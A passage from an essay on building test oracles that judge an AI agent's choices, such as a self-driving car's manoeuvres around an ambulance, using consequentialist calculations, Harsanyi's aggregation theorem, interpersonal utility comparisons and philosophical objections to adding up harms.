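In the running example, the person in the ambulance is 20 points worse off a month after the delay. With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, that loss counts as only 4.3 points, less than the immediate 5-point loss from mounting the kerb, so blocking the ambulance becomes the ideal. Few people would discount so steeply, and a factor of 0.95 per year leaves the loss at 19.9 points. But even the yearly factor shrinks a loss 50 years away to less than a tenth of its size, which matters for lasting harms such as a child's brain injury.

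Card and Smith doubt that there is a good reason to discount moral value. It is hard to see why a life should count for less because it is in the future if it doesn't count for less because it is far away. They concede that discounting is difficult to avoid in practice, since predictions get worse with time. Testers can handle this better by adjusting the probabilities, because a discount factor also shrinks the later effects that they can predict well. Ending a simulation early is an extreme form of discounting, because it gives everything afterwards a weight of zero. Card and Smith similarly criticise common fairness measures in machine learning because they cover only the immediate result of each decision.

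### Judging by what happened or by what was likely

Suppose the ambulance is behind the car, and the car could pull into a bay hidden by a parked van. One time in ten, somebody is standing in the bay. The car can pull in at once, or it can wait until its sensors have a view of the bay. Waiting harms the person in the ambulance by 8 points. These figures are invented, and the tolerance is still 6.

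| Course of action | Bay empty (probability 0.9) | Person in the bay (probability 0.1) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull in at once | 0 | −200 | −20 |
| Wait and look | −8 | −8 | −8 |

When the bay is empty, an oracle that judges by the actual outcome passes the car that pulled in and fails the car that waited, with a gap of 8. If the oracle judges by expected value instead, waiting is the ideal and pulling in fails with a gap of 12. The two oracles agree only when somebody is standing in the bay, so judging by actual outcomes would favour the reckless car nine times out of ten.

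The formula from King's College can be read as judging an action by its expected value or by its actual outcome, because it refers both to the percepts the car received and to the environment it was in. Expected value is the better basis for judging a design, since cars built to that design will encounter the same kind of situation again. Actual outcomes are still useful as evidence about the probabilities.

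The tester must also decide whose probabilities to use. Under what Card and Smith call the subjective interpretation, the right act is the one the agent has reason to believe will turn out best. They object that this seems to excuse anyone with a poor model of the world. For example, a car whose software treats every bay as empty would pass. A tester can avoid this by asking what a good model would infer from the percepts the car received. This suits black-box testing, because the tester supplied those percepts. But a manufacturer could still lower the standard by fitting worse sensors, so the tester may want to assume the percepts a properly equipped car would have had.

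The verdict can depend on small differences in probability. Pulling into the bay passes if the chance that somebody is in it is 7% or less, and fails at 8%. People both overestimate and underestimate small probabilities, so testers should estimate this one from data. Instead of maximising expected value, a tester could choose the action with the best worst case, a rule Stenseke mentions for risk-averse agents. Under that rule, the agent must wait even if the chance that somebody is in the bay is one in a million.

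### Repeated runs

When the car or its surroundings behave randomly, one run gives a poor estimate of the expected total. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest estimating a policy's value from sample runs. The tester repeats the scene, averages the totals and compares the average with the expected value of the ideal.

Averaging scores over repeated runs is slow when harms are rare and severe. A car that always pulls into the hidden bay has about a 35% chance of hurting no one in ten runs, which would give it a perfect average of 0. After 100 runs the standard error of the average is 6 points, as large as the tolerance, and reducing it to 2 points takes 900 runs. Recording which action the car chose on each run and scoring that action by its expected value is more efficient, because the only randomness left is in the car's choices.

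Averaging also lets good runs make up for bad ones. A car that waits on half its runs and pulls in blindly on the other half has an expected total of −14. Its gap is 6, so it narrowly passes, although half of its choices would fail if judged separately. Reporting the share of failing runs as well as the average would reveal this.

### Consequences too distant to know

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues that nobody can know which of their actions have the best consequences overall. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even delaying a few drivers can alter when couples conceive and therefore which children are born, and the effects multiply with each generation. The consequences people can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so Lenman considers them very weak evidence about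 which action is best.

A common reply is that unknown effects cancel out. If nothing suggests that the distant effects of mounting the kerb are better or worse than those of holding the lane, their expected value is the same for both actions, so they don't change the gap between the totals. Lenman rejects this because it relies on treating possibilities as equally likely whenever there is no evidence either way, a principle that philosophers dispute. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends the reply for cases like the car's, but not for cases where there are specific reasons to favour each side. For example, saving many lives in a poor country may change the size of its population, with good and bad effects that nobody knows how to weigh against each other. An oracle for an AI system that advises on aid or energy policy would face this difficulty.

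Card and Smith reply more briefly that people are not totally ignorant, and that trying to help others generally does more good than trying to harm them. Both replies concern expected consequences. They don't defend an oracle that judges by all actual consequences, because the actual distant effects of two options will almost never be equal.

Consequentialists also distinguish a standard of rightness from a method for making decisions. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard, so people can follow simpler rules from day to day. The car can likewise drive by rules, but the tester uses the principle as a standard and so has to calculate what it requires.

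### Hypothetical retrospection

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to expected value because it needs a number for every outcome. In his example, somebody can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is clearly worth more, but nobody can say how many apples would equal it. His alternative, hypothetical retrospection, asks the agent to imagine looking back from each possible outcome and judge whether the choice still seems defensible given what they knew when they made it. Someone who loses the toss can say that the chance of a holiday was worth it, but someone who took the apple can't defend giving up that chance.

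Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program that compares each outcome of one action with each outcome of the others. An outcome is attacked if another action's outcome is better, and the attack succeeds unless the action that led to the attacked outcome had better prospects beforehand. An action's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that are not successfully attacked, and the program chooses the most acceptable action.

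The test case is a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system can see that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending it would use their data without consent. If the system recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so recommending it raises the chance of a pass from 0.3 to 0.54 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

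If a pass is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the only outcome open to a successful attack is that the system ignores the book and the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. (One passage in the paper gives 0.3, but the other figures imply 0.7.) Recommending the book has an acceptability of 1 and ignoring it has 0.3, so the system recommends it. If discovery by the other students counts as −1, recommending has an expected value of 0.49, and the system still recommends the book. At −5, the expected value of recommending falls to 0.29, below the 0.3 for ignoring, so the system ignores the book.

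Maximising expected value would give the same choice each time, because when all the outcomes are on one scale, the action with the highest expected value can be defended against every attack, and every other action has at least one outcome that can't be. Apart from ties, the two methods can differ only when the tester adds something that a single scale leaves out.

Kolker and colleagues try two such additions. The first ranks some outcomes as immeasurably more important than others. If discovery by the other students is immeasurably worse than a failed test, the program ignores the book even if the chance of discovery is one in a million, which they acknowledge is a weakness. The second is a duty not to misuse data, applied alongside the value of a pass. Every outcome of recommending the book then breaks the duty, so the acceptability of recommending it is 0. Ignoring the book scores higher,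 but only 0.3, because the student will probably fail. If the student had no chance of passing without the book, both actions would score 0 and the method would give no reason to prefer either.

The method could serve as a test oracle that passes any agent that chooses an action with the highest acceptability, and testers could use the list of attacks to explain each failure. But acceptability is a probability, so it doesn't measure how much harm an agent did. The method doesn't reduce the work of prediction either, since Kolker and colleagues wrote out all ten outcomes and their probabilities by hand. They say its reasoning resonates with people, but they didn't test this claim.

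## What theorems say about weighted sums and comparing people

A tester could combine weighted effects by adding them, multiplying them, or looking only at whoever ends up worst off. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Bentham told people to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act without explaining why, and that Mill said little more about it. The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), but his theorem doesn't determine which weights testers should use.

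### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It relies on expected utility theory, whose axioms Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state as four conditions on a ranking of prospects:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
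- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of C into both doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

If a ranking meets all four conditions, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the two people who first proved this.

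Harsanyi's theorem, in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, has three assumptions. The first is that each person's ranking of prospects, by how good they are for that person, satisfies the axioms. The second is that the overall ranking, as an impartial observer would judge it, satisfies them too. The third is that the overall ranking respects the Pareto principle: a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for somebody. Together, these assumptions imply that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.

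The proof for two people, Ann and Bob, needs only coin tosses. Each person's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and their best has a utility of 1. An overall value of 0 means both get their worst outcome, and 1 means both get their best. An outcome X gives Ann a utility of a and Bob a utility of b, and we want to find its overall value, x.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings about X and tails gives both people their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann her part of X and Bob his worst, while tails gives Bob his part of X and Ann her worst. Either way, each person has a 50% chance of their part of X and a 50% chance of their worst. By the Pareto principle, the two tosses are equally good overall.
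2. The first toss has an overall value of x/2, because tails has a value of 0.
3. For Ann, her part of X is exactly as good as a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability a and otherwise her worst. Bob has his worst in either case, so the Pareto principle makes the two equally good overall. If w is the overall value of Ann having her best and Bob his worst, heads in the second toss has a value of a·w. By the same reasoning, tails has a value of b·v, where v is the overall value of Bob having his best and Ann her worst.
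4. The second toss therefore has a value of (a·w + b·v)/2. Since the tosses are equally good, x = w·a + v·b.

The proof assumes there are outcomes in which one person has their best and the other their worst. Harsanyi left this assumption unstated until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, because an ethical theory can cover situations that are merely possible.

Critics have attacked the other assumptions. Suppose Ann and Bob are both injured and need the only place in an ambulance, and taking either would be equally good. The axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than taking Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin is fairer because it gives both a chance. The Pareto principle is doubtful when people have false beliefs, since everyone may welcome a risk that they all underestimate. A tester largely avoids this problem by using a good model's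 probabilities instead of people's own. Kolker and colleagues' program violates continuity because it treats some outcomes as immeasurably worse than others, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Whether utility measures welfare

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, but the theorem's sum uses numbers constructed from rankings of gambles. These numbers put one person's outcomes in the same order as welfare does, but the sizes of the gaps between outcomes may differ.

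Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with a utility equal to the square root of welfare. Two people could each have 5 units of welfare, or one could have 10 and the other none. Total welfare is 10 either way, but total utility is about 4.5 for the even division and 3.2 for the uneven one, so the even division is better. Ranking divisions by this sum of utility is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Harsanyi's theorem is as compatible with prioritarianism as with utilitarianism.

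Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act on sums of utility while refusing to call them welfare, and called this a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed the point of the objection but was right not to be moved by it. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "welfare" did not refer to any one numerical scale. Her analogy, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat, is that a box "twice the size" of another could have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. On this view, Harsanyi chose one way of making the word precise, so there was no earlier, exact notion that he could have confused with utility. John Weymark, who had stated Sen's objection formally, granted in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored,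 but he still found the reply normatively inadequate.

The dispute affects how a tester may obtain the points in the sum. The theorem supports adding points if they come from comparisons of risks, such as the chance of death that would be as bad for a cyclist as definitely breaking a leg. Health economists also use the time trade-off, in which respondents judge how many years in a poor state are as good as one year in a good state. This method assumes welfare adds up over a lifetime, and it can put different gaps between outcomes than comparisons of risks do. In the person trade-off, respondents judge how many people in one state would balance one person in another. This method assumes harms to different people add up, so a tester can't use it as independent support for adding them.

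The theorem also implies that an impartial tester who is cautious about risks to one person can't be indifferent to how losses are divided between people. Suppose the tester thinks that losing 5 units of welfare for certain is better for a person than a 50% chance of losing 10. The tester must then prefer two people losing 5 each to one person losing 10.

### Why the weights stay open

In the proof, w is the overall value of Ann having her best outcome and Bob his worst. Setting a and b to 1 shows that w and v add up to 1, and the assumptions otherwise require only that both be positive. An observer can set w to 0.5 or 0.99 and satisfy them.

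Equal weights would not solve the problem either, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Suppose option A gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second person 0, while option B gives them 0 and 10 respectively. B has the higher total, but if a second tester multiplies the second person's numbers by 0.05, B's total falls from 10 to 0.5 and A ranks first.

| Option | First person | Second person | Sum | Second person, rescaled | New sum |
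|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both testers gave everyone a weight of 1, but B has the higher weighted sum on the original scale and A has the higher one on the new scale. Both scales fully represent the second person's ranking of outcomes and gambles, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent the same temperatures.

Economists widely agree that Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, write that the weights "may be arbitrarily chosen". *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) adds that no version of the theorem could guarantee equal weights without first giving meaning to the size of each person's utility numbers. Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen but concedes that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism. Harsanyi wrote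 in a 1955 footnote that further postulates could fix the weights only as far as people can compare utilities objectively.

Suppose an impartiality principle says that an outcome with Ann at welfare level 3 and Bob at level 7 is exactly as good as one with Ann at 7 and Bob at 3, and that the same holds for every pair of levels. Then raising Ann from 3 to 7 must add as much to the total as raising Bob from 3 to 7, so they have equal weight. But to apply the principle, a tester must already know when Ann and Bob are at the same level.

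Harsanyi's second theorem, about an impartial observer, has a similar requirement. The observer ranks situations as if equally likely to be anyone in them, with that person's tastes. The equal chances make the weights equal, but the observer still has to decide whether being Ann with a broken wrist is worse than being Bob in a delayed ambulance.

Harsanyi argued that people who accept his assumptions must act as if they could make such comparisons, whether or not the comparisons have an objective basis. In the ambulance example, a tester who gives the car a passing verdict for squeezing past the cyclist has in effect given the cyclist a weight of at most 1.1, even if the tester refuses to discuss weights.

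### What each rule needs to know

Sen proposed judging ethical rules partly by the information they need. For comparisons between people, the main distinction is between levels of well-being and differences in well-being. A tester compares levels when judging that the patient in the ambulance is worse off than the owner of the parked car, and differences when judging that the delay would harm the patient more than the scrape would harm the owner.

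| Rule | Comparisons between people it needs |
|---|---|
| Pareto: rank an option higher only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody | None |
| Maximin: choose the option whose worst-off person is best off | Levels |
| Weighted sum | Differences |
| Nash product: multiply everyone's gains over a fixed starting point | None, but each person needs a starting point |

The dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) uses the same distinction to separate utilitarianism from the philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule. The oracle uses only gaps, so it needs comparable differences but not comparable levels. Maximin needs no measure of how large a loss is. It also ignores how welfare is distributed above the minimum, as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out. If the person in the ambulance is the worst off whatever the car does, the rule would have the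 car injure any number of healthier people to save that person a minute.

The Nash product avoids the problem of units because rescaling one person's numbers multiplies every option's score by the same factor. But the product is 0 whenever someone gains nothing, so it can't rank options A and B in the table, each of which leaves one person at 0.

Ruling out all comparisons between people limits how their preferences can be combined. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises the impossibility theorem in Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. With at least three options and only each person's ranking of them, no rule can always produce a social ranking that meets three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks two options without regard to any others, and it doesn't simply copy one person's ranking. Sen showed that such rules do exist once some comparisons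 between people are allowed.

### Whether anyone can make the comparisons

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparing different people's satisfaction has no place in science, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. Arrow agreed, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

Harsanyi answered that people compare utilities all the time, for instance when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He attributed differences in the utility people get from the same situation to their genes, education and experience. If psychological laws connect these characteristics to utility, then the same function gives everyone's utility, based on what kind of person they are and what situation they are in. Nobody knows this function well, so people make mistakes, especially about those from other cultures. Harsanyi thought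 the comparisons were still meaningful, though uncertain.

This reply doesn't fully answer Robbins's point, because no amount of data about choices would reveal the unit. Harsanyi noted in 1955 that even two people with identical preferences among gambles could have utilities on different scales. He filled the gap with a rule of inductive reasoning. If two people don't differ in any observable way, it is unreasonable to assume that one feels everything twice as strongly as the other. Two cyclists of the same age with the same broken wrist should therefore get the same points. The rule is weaker when people do differ, and Harsanyi admitted that it may be impossible to tell how much the admirers of an obscure art form enjoy it. But he thought economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary pleasures and calamities, a group that includes most harms in traffic.

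Others have looked for a natural unit of happiness. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of counting the smallest increases in happiness that a person can notice. If each of these increases counts equally, people who notice finer differences gain more from the same improvement.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, compare people's utilities using a common unit outside their minds. The unit is an amount of some good, chosen so that adding t units raises everyone's utility by exactly t, whatever they had before. The good can be abstract, such as a proportional increase in everything a person consumes. They prove that when such a unit exists, a planner who uses it and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must add up the utilities. They don't claim that the resulting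 numbers reflect what people feel.

A common unit may not exist, and when several exist, the planner has to choose among them on other grounds. The choice can reverse a ranking. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, three households buy two goods, and a planner can raise the same revenue by taxing either. When losses are measured by proportional changes in consumption, taxing the first good causes a loss of 0.65 and taxing the second causes a loss of 0.88. When they are measured in money at fixed reference prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31. The ranking changes largely because one household has twice the budget of the others and spends most of it on the first good. The money measures in this example have no common unit, so testers do not necessarily solve the problem of comparison by converting every harm into money.

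### Normalising each person's scale

Another approach sets each person's unit from their own numbers. Range normalisation gives everyone's worst option a 0 and everyone's best a 1. It assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for each person. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for adding up utilities scaled this way, under the name relative utilitarianism. Caradonna and Raines show that relative utilitarianism differs from Harsanyi's sum only in its choice of unit.

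Variance normalisation divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. It assumes that this spread matters equally for each person. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer it to the alternatives.

With options A and B from the earlier table, range normalisation turns the second person's 10 into a 1, so both options total 1 and tie. Variance normalisation divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second, so both options total 2 and tie again. Neither method can avoid a tie here, because each person has only one difference to scale. Both methods remove the effect of an arbitrary unit, but they also remove any information about whose stake is larger.

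In the ambulance example, range normalisation makes mounting the kerb, the original ideal, the worst option. Each party is worse off under exactly one of the three options, so every loss becomes −1. Holding the lane and squeezing past the cyclist each total −1, while mounting the kerb totals −2 because it affects two people. The passenger's jolt now counts as much as the delay to the person in the ambulance. Variance normalisation produces the same ranking.

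The two methods can disagree when there are more options. In this made-up example, the first person finds each option either good or bad, while the second strongly prefers one of them.

| Option | First person | Second person | Total by range | Total by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.25 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.46 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Range normalisation favours A, while variance normalisation favours B. A and B would tie without C and D, even though neither C nor D is better than A for anybody. A tester can therefore change which sensible option is the ideal by adding a pointless manoeuvre to the list. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that any normalisation depends on such irrelevant options if it respects the Pareto principle and doesn't let one party dictate the result. Parties can also gain from misreporting their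 utilities.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a method that gives every party an equal say. They work mainly with moral theories instead of people, because someone unsure which theory is right faces the same problem of units. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose extremes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lies. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad under the second theory as going from the best extreme to the worst is under the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Variance normalisation gives less influence to a theory that sorts nearly everything into two groups.

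They also recommend normalising over all the situations a party might face instead of one at a time. When a choice has only two options, normalising within it is equivalent to majority voting, because everyone who isn't indifferent gets the same influence. Majority voting can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It would also let two drivers facing a slight delay outvote a cyclist facing death. If the scale instead covers everything that could happen to a person in traffic, a jolt is close to 0 and death is close to −1. This removes the absurd result in the ambulance example, but the tester then has to assume that the full range is equally large for a child and for a ninety-year-old.

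Giving each stakeholder an equal say is a poor way to measure harm, because in many accidents one party has much more to lose than another. It may still be a fair way to settle a dispute between stakeholders whose preferences can't be compared.

### When comparisons are only partly possible

There are many intermediate cases between comparing people's welfare exactly and not comparing it at all. Sen analysed them in 1970, using the example of Nero playing his fiddle while Rome burned. Most people would say that the Romans' total welfare fell, even if Nero was delighted. If comparisons were impossible, anybody could multiply Nero's utility by a large enough number to make the total rise. People can reject that conclusion by ruling out absurdly large numbers, without knowing the exact rate of exchange between Nero's delight and other people's suffering.

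Under Sen's rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher total on every set of weights that seems admissible. The rule reduces to the Pareto principle when any positive weights are admissible, and to the ordinary weighted sum when only one set is. As the tester narrows the range of admissible weights, the rule ranks more pairs of options.

Some pairs may have no exact ranking even in principle. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal either. His test is to improve one of them slightly. If a career in law and a career in music were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law better. If neither is better even after the rise, they weren't equal before it. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) argues that people can still compare such options.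 Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a series of slightly better sculptors could lead from that one to Michelangelo. Chang doubts that one small improvement could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. But neither is better and they aren't equal, so she calls them "on a par".

Two options can meet Raz's test when a weight is a range instead of a single number. Suppose the cyclist's weight is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.5. A fall with a loss of 10 points then has a weighted loss of between 8 and 15. At some weights in the range, this is better than a certain loss of 12 to somebody with a weight of 1, and at others it is worse. That is still true if the certain loss is reduced to 11.

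Incommensurability contradicts Harsanyi's completeness axiom, but utilities can still be added without that axiom. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem that assumes neither completeness nor comparisons between people. For a finite population, the overall ranking still follows expected total utility, but the utilities need not be single numbers, so two totals may not be comparable.

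### An oracle with three verdicts

Sen's rule gives a test oracle three possible verdicts. The tester finds the ideal and calculates the gap as before, once for each admissible set of weights.

- The agent passes if the gap is at most ε for every admissible set of weights.
- It fails if the gap is more than ε for every one.
- Otherwise the verdict is undetermined.

In the ambulance example, if the cyclist's weight can be anything from 0.8 to 1.5 and the other weights stay at 1, the gap for squeezing past ranges from 3 to 10. That range includes values on both sides of ε, which is 6, so the verdict is undetermined. Holding the lane fails because its gap is always 15, and mounting the kerb passes because it is always the ideal. Two of the three verdicts therefore don't depend on exactly how much a cyclist's injury should count. At least one weight, here the weight of the person in the ambulance,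 has to stay fixed for the tolerance to have a stable meaning.

A tester can check for a pass without trying every weight, by comparing the agent's action with each alternative in turn. In each comparison, the tester uses the highest admissible weight for everybody who would do better under the alternative and the lowest for everybody who would do worse. For squeezing past compared with mounting the kerb, the largest possible gap is 1.5 × 10 − 4 − 1 = 10. The agent passes if no alternative leads by more than ε on this calculation. To check for a fail, the tester has to find the weights most favourable to the agent. This takes a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation, because the same weights have to apply to all the alternatives at once.

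If a verdict is undetermined because the tester lacks information about how badly cyclists suffer, more research may narrow the range, but it won't if the harms are incommensurable or on a par. The tester should also keep uncertainty about weights separate from uncertainty about effects, since a better crash model reduces only the second.

The result depends on who sets the range of admissible weights. If any positive weight were admissible, the car could knock the cyclist over beside an empty bus bay and still avoid a fail, because a small enough weight would bring the gap below 6. A manufacturer that treated undetermined verdicts as passes would have a reason to argue for wide ranges. Publishing the share of undetermined verdicts would make this visible.

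Several undetermined verdicts can together justify a fail. Squeezing past the cyclist is within the tolerance only if the cyclist's weight, w, is at most 1.1. Suppose that in a second scene the car can't reach the kerb and holds the lane to spare the cyclist. Its gap is 20 − 10w, which is within the tolerance only if w is at least 1.4. No single weight puts both choices within the tolerance, so the tester can fail the car for the pair without knowing the right weight.

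## Thought experiments against adding up harms

Some critics object to adding up different people's losses at all, even if everyone agreed on the weights. They argue from imaginary cases in which most people reject the action with the highest total. They use these cases to challenge different steps in the calculation, so a good reply to one may not answer another.

### A donor, a technician and a scarce drug

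Five hospital patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Billy, a healthy passer-by, has organs that would save all five. If each death counts as −1 and everyone has a weight of 1, killing Billy totals −1 and leaving him alone totals −5. By this sum, killing him is the ideal, and a hospital that leaves him alone has a gap of 4 lives from that ideal.

A tester could reverse this result by giving Billy a weight above 5, but the weight would also apply where nobody has to be killed. If Billy and the five patients had the same infection, and there was only enough medicine for him or for the five, the hospital would have to treat Billy. The objection is to killing, which the sum treats like any other cause of death. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, points out that people can think one outcome is better than another and still think it wrong to kill somebody to bring it about.

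Consequentialists often reply that a hospital that killed passers-by would frighten people away from treatment, and that the total should include the resulting deaths. This is a good argument about real hospitals, but a critic can stipulate that nobody ever finds out about the killings.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made a different objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

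If waiting harms Jones by 100 points and the interruption harms each viewer by 0.01, leaving him there gives the better sum once the audience exceeds 10,000. With 100 million viewers, Jones's harm would need a weight above 10,000 to change the result, and a larger audience would require a larger weight. Scanlon holds that a principle must be justifiable to each person separately. Each viewer can complain only about missing 15 minutes of football, which is trivial compared with Jones's complaint. Scanlon does accept choosing by the number of people harmed when the individual harms are equally bad.

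John Taurek denied even that in a 1977 paper, *Should the Numbers Count?* In its main example, David needs a whole dose of a scarce drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Lawlor uses the same example in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. Taurek would toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. Sanders explains the toss as showing equal concern for what each person stands to lose, and the same reasoning would apply with ten billion people on the other side. Taurek also argued that losses to different people don't add up, since nobody suffers the total.

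Taurek argued in part that David could permissibly save himself, and that a stranger may therefore save him too. Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that this argument proves too much. People may also give some priority to their own minor pains, so by the same reasoning nobody would have to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Lawlor takes a middle position, that numbers matter but need not always be decisive.

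There is also a positive argument for saving the five. If the six people didn't yet know which of them would need the whole dose, each would have a five-in-six chance of survival under a policy of saving the five, compared with one in two under a coin toss, so all six would have reason to choose to save the five. This argument resembles Harsanyi's impartial observer and has the same weakness, because David already knows that he is the one who needs the whole dose when the drug is handed out.

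An oracle built on Taurek's view couldn't fail an agent in a single run, whether the agent gave the drug to the one person or the five. Over many runs, the oracle would check that each side got the drug about half the time. If an agent met this standard, three people would die per case on average, compared with one if it always saved the five.

### One death and five million headaches

Norcross thinks the intuitions behind such objections contradict one another. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, sets out three judgements that many people accept:

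- One premature death is worse than any number of people having a moderate headache for a day.
- Five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death is worse than one person dying.
- Five million people each having the headache is worse than the same people each running that risk.

The second judgement is plausible because the risks would kill five people on average. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is under 1%. The third fits how people behave, since they drive to a pharmacy for headache pills even though driving carries a small risk of death. But if the headaches are worse than the risks, and the risks are worse than one death, then five million headaches are worse than one death. That contradicts the first judgement, which is the one Norcross gives up.

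A weighted sum ranks the three. If a death counts as 1 million points of harm and a headache as 2, the one death adds up to 1 million points, the risks to an expected 5 million and the headaches to 10 million.

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross reaches the same conclusion in smaller steps. Hardly anyone would say one sprained ankle is worse than mild headaches for billions of people. Enough sprained ankles are likewise worse than one broken ankle, and the series continues through more serious injuries until some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than one death.

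A critic can reject one of the steps. The last is the most likely candidate, but rejecting it implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. The alternative is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross describes a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Without transitivity, each choice can be worse than one of the others, so the driver has no permissible option. A test oracle would then have no best option to measure an agent's choice against.

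Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that this argument relies on a false assumption. Such a chain certainly needs a finite number of steps. If the severities ran 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, with each drop half the previous one, the chain would never get below 50. But Norcross's named injuries run all the way from death to headaches, so a critic should be able to say where the chain breaks.

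Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades of lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 mph in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main cost would be longer journeys. Few people think it is wrong not to have one. He considers eight differences between this and killing somebody to prevent headaches, and finds none that justifies treating them differently:

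- The victims of higher limits are unknown. But a governor who bombs a city to kill its unidentified survivors acts no better than one who lists their names and has them shot.
- Drivers accept the risk. But children don't choose it, and neither do people who die from exhaust pollution.
- Society lets road victims die but doesn't kill them. To make the difference, killing one person would have to be worse than letting any number die. A sharpshooter who could stop a bomb from destroying all life on Earth only by shooting one man would then have to let it go off.

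He adds a case that involves no killing. Fred is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of headaches and hurrying to catch a train when he passes a drowning baby. People who refuse to kill to cure headaches also think that Fred must save the baby, so their refusal can't rest only on a rule against killing.

Carlson calls the analogy with speed limits dubious. One difference is that a higher limit gives almost everybody a small extra risk, including the people who breathe the fumes, whereas Jones is certain to bear all of his harm. Scanlon could therefore accept the higher limit and still favour freeing Jones. Testing a car's general driving policy is closer to setting a speed limit, but a test in which the car can see who is in the road is closer to Jones's case.

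### Harm measured from a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, keep the sum but change what goes into it. Each person has a default utility, d, and counts as harmed only if they end up below it. Let u be the person's actual utility and u′ what it would have been under some alternative action. If the agent's action, rather than the alternative, caused the outcome, then

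harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

The loss runs from the default or the alternative, whichever is lower, down to what actually happened. With several alternatives, the largest result counts.

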